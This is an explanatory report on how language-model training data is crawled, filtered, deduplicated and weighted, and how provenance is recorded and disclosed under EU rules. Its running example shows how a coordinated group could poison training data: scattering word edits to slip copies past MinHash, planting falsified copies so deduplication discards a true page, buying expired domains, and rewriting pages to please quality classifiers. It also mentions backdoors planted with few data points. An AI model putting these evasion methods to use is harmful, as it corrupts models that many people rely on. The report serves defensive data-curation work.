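# Deduplication, Source Caps and Independence Weighting in AI Training Data

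## How training data is assembled and where contributors gain influence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the training data, by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit those documents well. The model's output on a subject depends heavily on which documents the collection includes and how often each one appears in training. Much of the training data comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, including people who want to change models' output.

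Four practices give developers some control over who supplies the data and in what proportion. Deduplication finds identical or nearly identical texts and keeps fewer of them, often only one. A source cap limits how much one website or owner may supply. Provenance records document where a text came from, who produced it and what happened to it afterwards. Independence weighting gives less weight to a source that probably repeats another.

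Developers who use these practices want to limit the leverage of coordinated groups, meaning how much contributors acting on a common plan can change the trained model's behavior. They also want to keep rare knowledge, meaning facts that only a few documents or sources state. These aims conflict because a small town's flood records may appear on as few pages as a lie someone posted last week.

### From web page to training text

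Assembling training data starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers rely on the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts and 33.1 million registered domains (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). A host is the full network name that serves a page, and a web domain is the registered name the host belongs to. *Data Scout* (2026), a paper on targeted crawling, gives the example of cs.cmu.edu as a host and cmu.edu as its registered domain.

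Here, a source means whoever decides what a text says, whether a person, an organisation or a group acting together. One source can own sixty web domains, and a single discussion forum can carry thousands of sources, so it is hard to tell sources apart. Engineers, however, often call a whole dataset, such as "books" or "code", a source, and *Organize the Web*, by Wettig, Lo and colleagues, uses "domain" for a subject area or a type of text. In this report, "dataset" means a part of the data and "topic" means a subject area.

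No crawler fetches everything. Common Crawl decides how many pages to take from each web domain mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one reaches a site by following links from the rest of the web. For a web domain *x* it is

H(*x*) = Σ 1 / d(*y*, *x*)

where the sum runs over all other web domains *y*, and d(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. If no path exists, the term is zero. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained in a reply to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that a web domain's rank on this measure sets how many of its addresses the crawler samples. Nagel had earlier told Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, that the crawler skips the remaining addresses once a host or web domain reaches its limit.

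A group that wants its pages in the archive therefore gains far more from outside links than from links among its own sites. Sixty sites that link only to one another add at most 59 to each site's sum. Common Crawl's link graph for the winter of 2025–26 contains a block of 32.4 million web domains that can all be reached from one another by following links. A single link from any domain in that block brings all 32.4 million into a site's sum, and they would add more than three million even if each were ten links away.

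Many sites are missing from Common Crawl. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compared its lists for July to September 2026 with national registries. The lists cover 13.4% of registered names under .de and 23.7% under .sk. Even the Polish list, which Lawenda extended with nine earlier crawls, covers only 31.0%. Some of the missing names have no working site, while others belong to sites that block the crawler. Crawls also cover some sites more fully than others. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, estimates that one crawl in early 2024 did not fetch about 58 million known pages that a quality filter would have kept, disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that unfetched pages resemble fetched pages on the same host. If it is roughly right, some rare knowledge is lost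 before any filtering.

A contributor can also gain influence at this step by editing its pages often. *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026) explains that the crawler returns more often to pages that change than to pages that stay the same. A frequently edited site therefore leaves more copies across crawls than a static archive does, and developers usually pool many crawls. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes starting with 252.6 billion documents, including repeats, from 104 crawls.

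A document is the unit that developers count, usually the text of one web page after an extractor has removed menus, advertisements and code. The choice of extractor affects which pages stay in the dataset. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors and then through identical filters, and different pages survived. A page can be dropped because of how a particular extractor handles its layout.

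Filtering removes more documents than any other step. For Olmo 3, developers blocked the addresses of known spam and adult sites, then removed documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. This cut the number of documents by about 85%, to 38.8 billion. Developers set the thresholds by judgement, and their choices have large effects. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dataset from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that a conventional set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the team's looser set kept 34.2 billion. One change lowered the minimum length from about 50 words to about 25, so a forty-word catalogue entry at a local archive would now be long enough.

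Many developers also score documents with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise text that looks useful. Contributors who know what the classifier scores highly have an advantage. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its "educational" score enough to get it into the training data. An organisation with a writing tool can rewrite every page it owns this way, which a volunteer running a local archive probably won't think to do.

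Deduplication takes away the influence a contributor gains by copying text, at least where software can recognise the copies. The Olmo 3 developers removed exact copies and near-duplicates (texts that share most of their wording with another), which reduced their collection from 38.8 billion web documents to 9.7 billion.

### Mixture weights and exposures

Developers measure the surviving text in tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into before training. They then decide what share of the training text to draw from each part of the data, called that part's mixture weight. As Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data, Data Everywhere*, a guide from the chip company NVIDIA, the weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the rest.

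How often a single page appears in training depends on both the mixture weight of its part of the data and the amount of text sharing that weight. An exposure is one appearance of a given fact or text during training. If a part of the data holds *T* tokens and has mixture weight *w*, and the whole training run uses *B* tokens, then each document in that part gets *wB*/*T* exposures on average. The calculation for the main training stage of Olmo 3 is as follows.

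| Part of the data | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Mixture weight | Average exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
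| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

A mathematical web page thus gets about eight times the exposures of an ordinary one, although web pages as a whole have thirty times the mixture weight. Exposures also vary among web pages. The Olmo 3 developers sorted these pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, and gave the better tiers more exposures by showing the model some texts more than once, which is called upsampling. Their published example drops the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. A contributor who moves a page from the middle of the ranking into the top tier multiplies its exposures without publishing anything new.

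Not every developer upsamples. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose developers weighted each part of the training data in proportion to its size. The training run covered 89% of the available text and repeated no document. However, two of the parts come from overlapping web crawls, and the developers did not remove near-duplicates between them, so a page in both could still have appeared twice in training.

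By their account, each exposure to a document is also small. Software draws documents at random according to the weights, joins them end to end with a separator between them, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens. The model was adjusted 80,957 times, and for most of the run each adjustment used about 4.7 million tokens. The average page in the largest web part has 1,252 tokens, or 0.03% of the text used in one such adjustment.

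Later stages of training can increase a page's share of the training data. After the main stage, the Olmo 3 developers continued training on a selection of 100 billion tokens, 22.5% of which came from high-scoring web pages. A page's share of this selection is about 59 times its share of the main mixture, because the selection is much smaller.

### Claim A and claim B

An invented example illustrates these effects with numbers. One organisation has spread a false claim, Claim A, over many sites, while a few unconnected sites state a true claim, Claim B.

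| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Web domains | 60, all run by one organisation | 6, unconnected |
| Pages | 600, ten on each web domain | 12: seven at one local archive, one on each of the other five |
| Wording | 500 near-duplicates of 20 master texts (25 copies each); 100 individually written pages | All 12 worded differently |

The raw ratio is 600 pages to 12, or 50 to 1 in favour of the false claim.

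The example also shows why the two aims conflict. Software that sorts billions of documents works from wording, addresses, links and dates, none of which shows whether a claim is true. A rule that kept only claims found on at least twenty web domains would keep claim A and delete claim B. Protecting every unusual text would save claim B, but also the 100 pages that the organisation wrote individually. Li and colleagues write that developers face the same difficulty, since very selective filters remove specialist knowledge and strict deduplication can delete technical documents merely because they share a vocabulary. They also argue that masses of repetitive pages crowd out such knowledge, so removing copies can sometimes serve both aims.

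### Share and count

An organisation's share of a training set depends on the size of the set as well as on the number of pages it contributes. If all 600 of the organisation's pages had entered the data for OPEN-1B, which holds 332 million documents, they would have made up 0.00018% of it. In the main Olmo 3 mixture of 3.87 billion documents, the same 600 pages would make up about 0.000016%, a share almost twelve times smaller.

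The fall in a coordinated group's share of the training data protects the model only if the group's influence depends on that share. In that case, the group has to publish more to keep up as the data grows. If influence depends instead on the number of pages, 600 pages have as much effect in a huge collection as in a small one. Donaghy and colleagues take this second possibility seriously for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and cite earlier work in which a few data points were enough to plant one.

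A share is also unclear unless its total is stated. Pages stating claim A make up a tiny fraction of all documents, but 98% of the 612 pages that state either claim. The model's answer to a question about a narrow subject draws on what the data contains about that subject, so the smaller total may well be more relevant.

The effect of a limit depends on the same distinction. Suppose a developer caps each web domain at 0.01% of documents. In a mixture the size of Olmo 3's, that cap allows 387,000 pages per domain, so it would not affect the organisation behind claim A, which has ten pages on each of its domains. A limit of five pages per domain would halve the number of the organisation's pages in the mixture.

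These figures are all page counts, which are only a proxy for influence on the model. A page that the crawler misses has no influence, while one in the top quality tier may appear seven times in training. Equal exposures may not have equal effects either. A model trained on 25 copies of a master text might learn its phrasing better than its claim, and a single page might be enough to influence the model on a subject that nothing else in the data mentions. The later sections test the assumption that more pages mean more influence.

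## What counts as one source, and how origins are recorded

The organisation behind claim A has 50 pages for every one from its opponents. That ratio changes a great deal when a developer counts something other than pages.

| Unit | Claim A | Claim B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 600 | 12 | 50 to 1 |
| Web domain | 60 | 6 | 10 to 1 |
| Original text | 120 | 12 | 10 to 1 |
| Owner | 1 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

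The 120 original texts are the 20 master texts plus the 100 pages that the organisation wrote individually. Only the count of owners puts the true claim ahead, and owners are much harder for software to count than pages or domains. Software can read a page's host and domain from its address and find repeated texts by comparing their wording, but the address does not contain the owner's name. Authors are even harder to count, because many pages name no author and anyone can invent a byline.

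### Five hard cases

The choice of unit hardly matters for most personal and small-business sites, because one person or firm owns the domain and decides what every page says. The table below uses invented numbers to show five cases where it does matter. The last column gives the actual number of sources.

| Case | Pages | Hosts | Web domains | Owners | Authors | Original texts | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
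| 1,000 people each write one post on a blogging platform | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One organisation runs 60 sites (claim A) | 600 | 60 | 60 | 1 | Unknown | 120 | 1 |
| 200 newspapers with 80 owners print one news agency report | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 mirror sites copy an encyclopedia article by 12 editors | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| A reader comments under a journalist's article | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

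Counting each web domain as one source gives the wrong number in all five cases. It counts too few sources for the blogging platform, where 1,000 writers are treated as one, and for the reader's comment. It counts too many for the organisation with 60 sites, the agency report and the encyclopedia article.

Counting each host as one source separates the writers on a blogging platform only if the platform gives each writer a separate host, such as alice.blogs.example. If the platform uses addresses like blogs.example/alice, all the writers share one host and count as one source. Counting by owner also groups them together, even though the company that owns the platform doesn't decide what they write.

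Agency reports are less clear-cut than the table shows. An editor at each newspaper chose to print the report, so 200 printings are some evidence that editors found it believable, but they do not add a second reporter who saw the event. A mirror adds even less evidence, because a program usually makes it and nobody needs to read it. Unrelated sites may also publish articles scripted by a government, a practice covered later with other campaigns.

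A comment has the same web address as the page it appears on. A developer who trusts a newspaper's domain therefore also trusts anyone who can post under its articles, which makes comments attractive to campaigners. Developers can leave comments out, but they then lose anything the readers knew and the journalist did not. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) set their extractor to drop comments when building *RefinedGAW*, a dataset drawn from the websites of German universities.

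Counting original texts gives the right answer in four of the five cases. It fails for claim A because the organisation wrote 120 different texts, and it could easily use a writing tool to make all 600 different. This is a serious weakness because claim A is the only case in which someone is trying to look like many sources.

### Hilltop's test for affiliated hosts

Search engineers faced this problem more than 25 years ago. *When Experts Agree*, by Bharat and Mihaila, described an experimental search engine called Hilltop, which ranked pages on popular subjects by the links they received from "expert" pages. An expert page was a directory of links on some subject, such as an enthusiast's list of chess sites, and had to link to several unconnected hosts (five, in their example). They found 2.5 million such pages among about 140 million in the index of AltaVista, a search engine of the time.

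Anyone who wanted to promote a site could have made many such directories, so Hilltop needed a test of independence. It showed a page only if experts on at least two hosts linked to it, and those hosts could be affiliated neither with each other nor with the page. If two affiliated experts linked to the same page, Hilltop kept only the higher-scoring link. Two hosts counted as affiliated if they met either of these conditions:

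- **Shared address block.** Every server has a numeric internet address, which at that time normally had four parts. Hosts whose addresses began with the same three parts, such as 203.0.113.5 and 203.0.113.80, were affiliated. Such a block holds 256 addresses.
- **Shared name.** The software removed endings that very many hosts use, such as .com or .co.mx, and compared the last remaining word. By this test www.ibm.com and ibm.co.mx are affiliated, because both leave "ibm".

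Hilltop also treated affiliation as transitive. If host X was affiliated with Y, and Y with Z, then X and Z counted as affiliated even without direct evidence. Bharat and Mihaila acknowledged that this rule would sometimes group unconnected hosts, and that the address test would do the same when independent sites rented space from the same company. They accepted these errors because they preferred wrongly grouping some hosts to missing real affiliations.

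That was a reasonable choice for a search engine that handled only popular subjects. Losing a few votes does little harm when hundreds of directories cover chess, and Hilltop returned no results when it found too few experts. A developer who wants to keep rare knowledge can tolerate fewer such errors, as the running example shows.

Suppose the organisation behind claim A keeps 59 of its 60 sites in one address block. The test correctly joins them. The organisation puts the last site in another block, which happens to contain the local archive, and gives the site the same name as one of the 59, but with a different ending. The shared name joins this site to the 59, the shared block joins it to the archive, and so the chain rule puts the archive in one group with all 60 sites. Seven of the twelve pages that state claim B now appear to come from the organisation that denies it. The organisation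 could also escape the test by renting space from 60 companies and choosing 60 unrelated names.

The two conditions can also conflict. A large blogging platform that gives each writer a separate host might have so many hosts that its own name counted as a common ending, which would correctly separate the writers. But the platform would probably serve them all from neighbouring addresses, so the address test would join them again. That test would join many more unrelated sites today than it did in 1999, because delivery networks now serve large numbers of them from the same servers.

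### How concentrated real datasets are

The choice of unit also affects how concentrated a dataset looks. Wettig and colleagues counted web domains in a 200-billion-token sample of filtered Common Crawl text. About 18,500 domains, or roughly one in 800, had more than 1,000 documents each, and the other 14.7 million had fewer. The organisation's ten-page sites and the local archive are both among these smaller domains, so a developer who inspects only the largest domains will see neither.

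In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten datasets, including mC4 and C4, which both draw on Common Crawl. In the English part of mC4, google.com supplies over 5% of the documents, or more than 196 million. In C4, the largest site supplies less than 0.05%, or fewer than about 182,000. Since the archive is the same, the hundredfold gap in share must come largely from the choice of crawls and filters.

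Elazar and colleagues name both nytimes.com and patents.google.com as the largest site in C4. The patent site apparently leads when they count tokens instead of documents. They use "domain" for the full host name, so their figures separate patents.google.com from Google's other hosts. Even so, this domain is too coarse to count as one source, because inventors and lawyers at many companies wrote the texts on it.

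The gap between hosts' shares of documents and of tokens is much larger in RefinedGAW, which Idahl and colleagues built from 26 crawls from 2012 to 2025 that started from about 150 university domains. Among its web pages, the eight hosts with the most text supply 33.4% of the tokens but only 4.5% of the documents. The top host alone supplies 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents. Its documents average about 213,000 tokens, while the median web page has 337. A limit on tokens would cut that host heavily, but it would hardly be affected by a limit on documents.

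The PDF files in the same dataset are spread more evenly across hosts than the web pages are. The top eight hosts supply 12.6% of the PDF tokens and 12.1% of the PDF documents. It takes 162 hosts to reach half of all PDF tokens, compared with 37 for web pages. Idahl and colleagues warn that a host is not an institution, since one university may run dozens of them. Grouping those hosts under the university's web domain would combine thousands of researchers who disagree with one another in print into one unit.

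### What a provenance record contains

A developer can correct for any of this only if the dataset still records where each text came from. The following fields are the most useful.

| Field | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Where the crawler found the text | Who controls the site and who wrote the page |
| Crawl date | When the crawler fetched the page | When the author published it |
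| Content hash | A short code computed from the text, which changes if any character changes | Whether the change concerns a date or a claim |
| Licence | The permission that the publisher states | Whether the publisher had the right to give it |
| Duplicate cluster | Which other documents have the same or nearly the same text | Who wrote the text first |
| Processing steps | Which extractor, filters and software versions the developer used | What the discarded parts of the page contained |

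RefinedGAW records the origins of its texts in unusual detail. Idahl and colleagues started with 1.88 billion captures of web pages, where each capture is one visit by the crawler to one address. Extraction left 786 million texts, and removing exact copies left 111 million. A developer can store each of these texts once and still know its history, because the dataset records which crawls it appeared in, how often the crawler captured it, the addresses and times of capture, and links to different texts that the same address served at other times.

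The hash in RefinedGAW identifies the extracted text, so it can change even when the original file doesn't. Idahl and colleagues downloaded PDFs again and found many that matched the archived files exactly, but only 36% of those produced the stored text when processed again. Their text recognition software does not give the same result every time. Without a record of the processing steps, a developer could mistake such a difference for an edit by the publisher.

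Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) paid close attention to licences when they built *Common Corpus*, a collection of about 2 trillion tokens that are out of copyright or openly licensed. They recorded the source address and licence for the vast majority of it. Where no established library or archive vouched for the rights to an old text, they checked the author's lifetime and the work's date themselves. Those two facts also help to identify a source, and ordinary web datasets rarely include them.

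Developers mostly use provenance fields to choose texts before training, but some experiments also show the model a label for each text's source.

### What disappears when one copy survives

Many pipelines keep one copy from each group of duplicates and discard the addresses of the others. The remaining copy of the agency report in 200 newspapers may then appear to be the work of one local paper, chosen more or less at random. The developer can no longer tell that the agency wrote it, that 199 other papers printed it, or which paper printed it first. Even RefinedGAW, which keeps all the addresses, assigns each text to a single host when it measures how much text each host supplies.

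The loss is worse for claim A. Removing near-duplicates reduces the 500 copies to 20 master texts, and the 20 survivors may sit on 20 different web domains with nothing in common. Before the copies disappeared, they were good evidence that one organisation ran the sites. Each master text appears on 25 sites, assuming that no site has it twice, and so connects 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs of sites. The 20 master texts together make 6,000 such connections. There are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs among 60 sites, so an average pair shares

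6,000 / 1,770 ≈ 3.4 texts

out of the ten pages on each site. The six sites that state claim B share none. A developer who keeps the duplicate clusters can therefore find the organisation's network from its own copying, and can then treat its 100 individually written pages as part of the network too.

Shared text does not prove shared ownership, however. Two newspapers with different owners may print hundreds of the same agency reports, and a mirror site copies every article from an encyclopedia that has no control over it. A developer would need to exclude text from known agencies and reference works, or accept that the method groups sites that repeat one another for any reason. That may be enough for many purposes, since repeated text adds little evidence whoever owns the site.

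Investigators who trace networks of websites also compare registration records, security certificates, and the account numbers that sites use for advertising and visitor statistics. Each method has limits. Registrars now withhold most private owners' names from the public, and a web agency may use one account for several unrelated clients. Extractors also discard the page code that contains the account numbers, so a developer has to look for them in the raw pages.

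### Why an address settles so little

An address identifies a place on the web, whose owner and text can both change. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how this could let an outsider alter a dataset. Some datasets were lists of addresses whose contents users downloaded themselves, and some of the listed domains had expired. Anyone could buy those domains and serve new material to all later users from addresses that the dataset's makers had once checked. Carlini and colleagues also described how a contributor could edit a page just before a scheduled copy of the site, leaving moderators no time to undo the change.

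In the running example, suppose that the local archive stops paying for its domain and the organisation buys it. The addresses in an old list stay the same, but seven of the twelve pages behind claim B can now state claim A. Other sites' old links to the archive still lead to the domain, so the organisation also gets whatever crawl priority those links gave it.

A developer who stores the text when crawling it avoids this risk for that copy. Where the law or a licence prevents sharing the text, a dataset can include a content hash beside each address so users can reject any page that has changed. RefinedGAW shows how much such a check would reject. Idahl and colleagues published only addresses, hashes and other metadata, and a tool for refetching the pages, because the European rules on redistributing text are unsettled.

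A test of the tool on August 3, 2026 used 10,000 web-page records, with results weighted to represent the whole collection. Only 36% of the pages would still download. About 9% of all the pages gave text close to the archived version, and 5% gave exactly the same text. A strict hash check would therefore reject about six of every seven pages that downloaded, mostly because of harmless changes, since even a new date in the footer changes the hash. The share of pages that would download fell with age, from three quarters for the June 2025 crawl to 19% for February 2013.

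A quarter of all records failed because their pages no longer existed. Another 21% failed because the site's robots.txt file, which states what automated programs may fetch, now excluded the tool, and another 13% because the host name no longer led to a server. Some of these host names may be open for anyone to register, although a university usually keeps its web domain and retires a single host under it.

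Permission to use a page can change as well. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, audits the sources of AI training data and the terms on which publishers allow its use. An early audit of more than 1,800 datasets found that popular hosting sites often omitted or misstated the datasets' licences. Langlais and colleagues cite the group's 2024 finding that websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. In one year, publishers had also placed new restrictions on 5% of all tokens in C4, and a disproportionate share of those tokens came from the best-maintained sites. A dataset's makers therefore need the date of each permission as well as its wording. They may also lose careful publishers faster than careless ones, which would give groups that want their pages crawled a larger share of the data.

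### What the European Union requires developers to disclose

Outsiders rarely see these records. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary. Its main stated aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it also mentions researchers who study a model's limitations.

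A developer that runs its own crawler, or pays someone to run one, must name the crawler, give the period of collection and describe the kinds of site it visited. It must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped. A small or medium-sized company needs to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list gives domains in the form example.com, so a blogging platform appears once, however many people write on it.

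In a collection with as many web domains as the sample that Wettig and colleagues studied, a list of ten per cent of them would have about 1.5 million names, and only 18,500 of those domains would have more than 1,000 documents. The organisation's 60 sites might make the list if their pages were long enough. But under the template, developers don't have to give the owner of each domain or the amount of text from it, so readers would see 60 seemingly unrelated names. The list would be most useful to someone who already knew the network's domains and wanted to check whether a developer had scraped them.

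The requirement also has a large gap, because it covers only pages that the developer scraped, and the template treats a Common Crawl archive as a public dataset. For a large public dataset, the developer only has to give its name and a link, and describe how it selected any part it used. A developer that takes all its web text from Common Crawl therefore doesn't have to list any web domains. An outsider can look up a domain in Common Crawl's index, but the index doesn't show whether the domain's pages passed the developer's filters.

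To protect trade secrets, the European Commission also does not require developers to disclose mixture weights. Developers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Even a complete list of domains would not show how many times a model was trained on a site's pages.

The obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar document in which Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows privacy law. Of the five documents, they scored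 Microsoft's lowest and the one for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, highest.

The situation had improved by August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries on pages that took a long manual search to find. Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal website, points out that nobody keeps a central register. The lab's separate tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models whose summaries it could not find.

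The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can check whether a company has completed the template correctly and can demand changes. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

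## Deduplication: what it removes and what it leaves

Counting original texts instead of pages cuts claim A's lead from 50:1 to 10:1, but only if software can identify which of the organisation's pages are copies. Software finds identical pages easily and lightly edited ones fairly well, but it is much worse at finding pages that make the same point in different words.

### Identical pages and passages

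The check that takes the least compute keeps one page per web address. Software can then compare the texts' content hashes. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) that some pipelines first put the text into a standard form so that trivial differences don't change the hash. For its open-weight model Beam, the company Reflection reduced 245 billion web pages to 97 billion by comparing hashes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

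Many developers save memory with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Each text's hashes pick out a few positions, and the software sets those bits to one. If a new text's positions all hold ones already, the software treats the text as a repeat and drops it. Sometimes other texts have set those bits by chance, and the software drops a unique page. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a filter with an error rate of 0.1% that cut 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion. At that rate, the filter could have wrongly removed up to about 40 million unique pages.

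Hashing whole pages removes no copies of claim A if each copy carries the name of its own site. A stricter method is to look for repeated passages, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) introduced a way to find every run of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once. *GneissWeb* (2025) adapted it to keep the first occurrence and cut the later ones, but processed each crawl in separate portions, so a passage can still survive once in every portion.

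### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Most developers look for near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings used for FineWeb, an open English dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

1. It breaks each text into all its runs of five consecutive words. "The river flooded the mill in 1931" has three such runs.
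2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the smallest number for the whole text.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each text a signature of 112 numbers.
4. It divides the signature into 14 groups of eight. Two texts match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
5. It joins matching texts into clusters and keeps one randomly chosen text from each.

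The method works because of a fact about the smallest numbers. Define the similarity of two texts as

*s* = (runs that occur in both texts) / (different runs that occur in either text)

Every run in the combined set has the same chance of receiving the smallest number. The two texts' smallest numbers agree if that run occurs in both texts, which has probability *s*. All eight numbers in a group therefore agree with probability *s*^8, and the chance that no group agrees is (1 − *s*^8)^14. The software thus detects the pair with probability

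1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14

The groups also greatly reduce the number of comparisons. Ten billion pages make about 5 × 10^19 pairs, too many to compare, so the software sorts the groups and compares only texts that have at least one group in common. This technique is called locality-sensitive hashing.

Changing one word breaks the five runs that contain it. A 500-word page has 496 runs, so changing *k* widely spaced words gives a similarity of about (496 − 5*k*) / (496 + 5*k*). The table applies both formulas. Its last column uses the settings of RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo et al., 2023) reports 9,000 hashes per document, in 450 groups of 20.

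| Similarity | Scattered words changed in a 500-word page | Detected with FineWeb's settings | Detected with RefinedWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 50 | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 0.5 | 33 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 25 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 18 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 14 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 8 | 98.8% | Almost always |

RefinedWeb's settings separate similar from dissimilar texts more sharply, but need 80 times as many hashes. Penedo and colleagues accepted the extra uncertainty in order to compute fewer hashes. The sharper settings are easier to evade if the copies differ enough.

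The position of the changes matters as much as their number. Rewriting 33 consecutive words breaks only 37 runs and leaves a similarity of 0.86, which MinHash detects 99% of the time with FineWeb's settings. MinHash is therefore good at finding templated pages, where only a name or a paragraph differs.

Copies are also easier to detect when there are many of them. Clustering works by chains, like Hilltop's test for affiliated hosts, so a copy joins a cluster if it matches any member. If every pair among the 25 copies of a master text had a similarity of only 0.5, the software would still find about 16 of the 300 pairs, which could reduce the 25 copies to as few as nine clusters on average. At a similarity of 0.8, all 25 would almost certainly end up in one cluster.

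### Wrong matches and the choice of survivor

MinHash ignores the order of the runs in a text, and long documents are more likely to match by mistake. Albalak and colleagues describe one project that exempted documents over 6,000 characters for this reason and searched them for repeated passages instead. Reflection uses MinHash only to propose matches. It then checks most of them by counting the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, which takes order into account. To save time, it skips this check for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters. This stage removed 52.6% of the tokens in Beam's web data, excluding the non-English part.

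Neither method distinguishes trivial differences from important ones. If a local archive publishes a page for each year's floods on a standard form, the pages may differ only in a date and a water level. A deduplication program could keep one year's page and delete the others.

The same limitation lets a coordinated group use deduplication to remove a true page. Suppose the organisation behind claim A copies one of the archive's pages to 24 of its own sites and changes only the sentence that contradicts its claim. All 25 versions fall into one cluster, and if deduplication keeps one at random, there is a 96% chance that it deletes the original and keeps a falsified copy.

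Other rules for choosing which version to keep change these odds. The K2-V2 developers prefer documents from curated datasets to Common Crawl pages, and newer documents to older ones. If every version came from Common Crawl, the preference for newer pages would favour the forgeries. Reflection keeps the version from the source it ranks higher, which protects the archive's version only if Reflection ranks the archive above the organisation's sites.

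### Memorisation of edited copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that copies edited to get past the filter lose little of their influence on the model. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and hid ten versions of each passage in its own book. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the books and tested whether its predictions revealed which passages it had seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

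| Versions of each passage in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Shilov and colleagues found that replacing four evenly spaced tokens in each passage was enough to get the copies past a filter for 50-token repeats. Such near-copies occur naturally too. In the Pile, an older open dataset, almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined also had at least one version with four or fewer tokens replaced.

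Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports later work by the university's researchers, in which a near-copy with 10% of its text changed kept 60–80% of an exact copy's effect on memorisation. Scattered changes to 10% of a 500-word page give a similarity of 0.33, and FineWeb's settings find one in 500 pairs at that level. The organisation could therefore keep most of the effect of its copies while hiding nearly all of them from MinHash. However, these experiments measured how well a model memorises wording, and a model can memorise a passage without repeating its claim when someone asks about the subject.

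### Matching by meaning

Semantic deduplication tries to find texts that mean the same thing, whatever words they use. Albalak and colleagues describe a method called SemDeDup, which starts by using a small language model to turn each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. The software sorts the documents into rough groups and, within each group, measures the angle between every two embeddings *u* and *v*:

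similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

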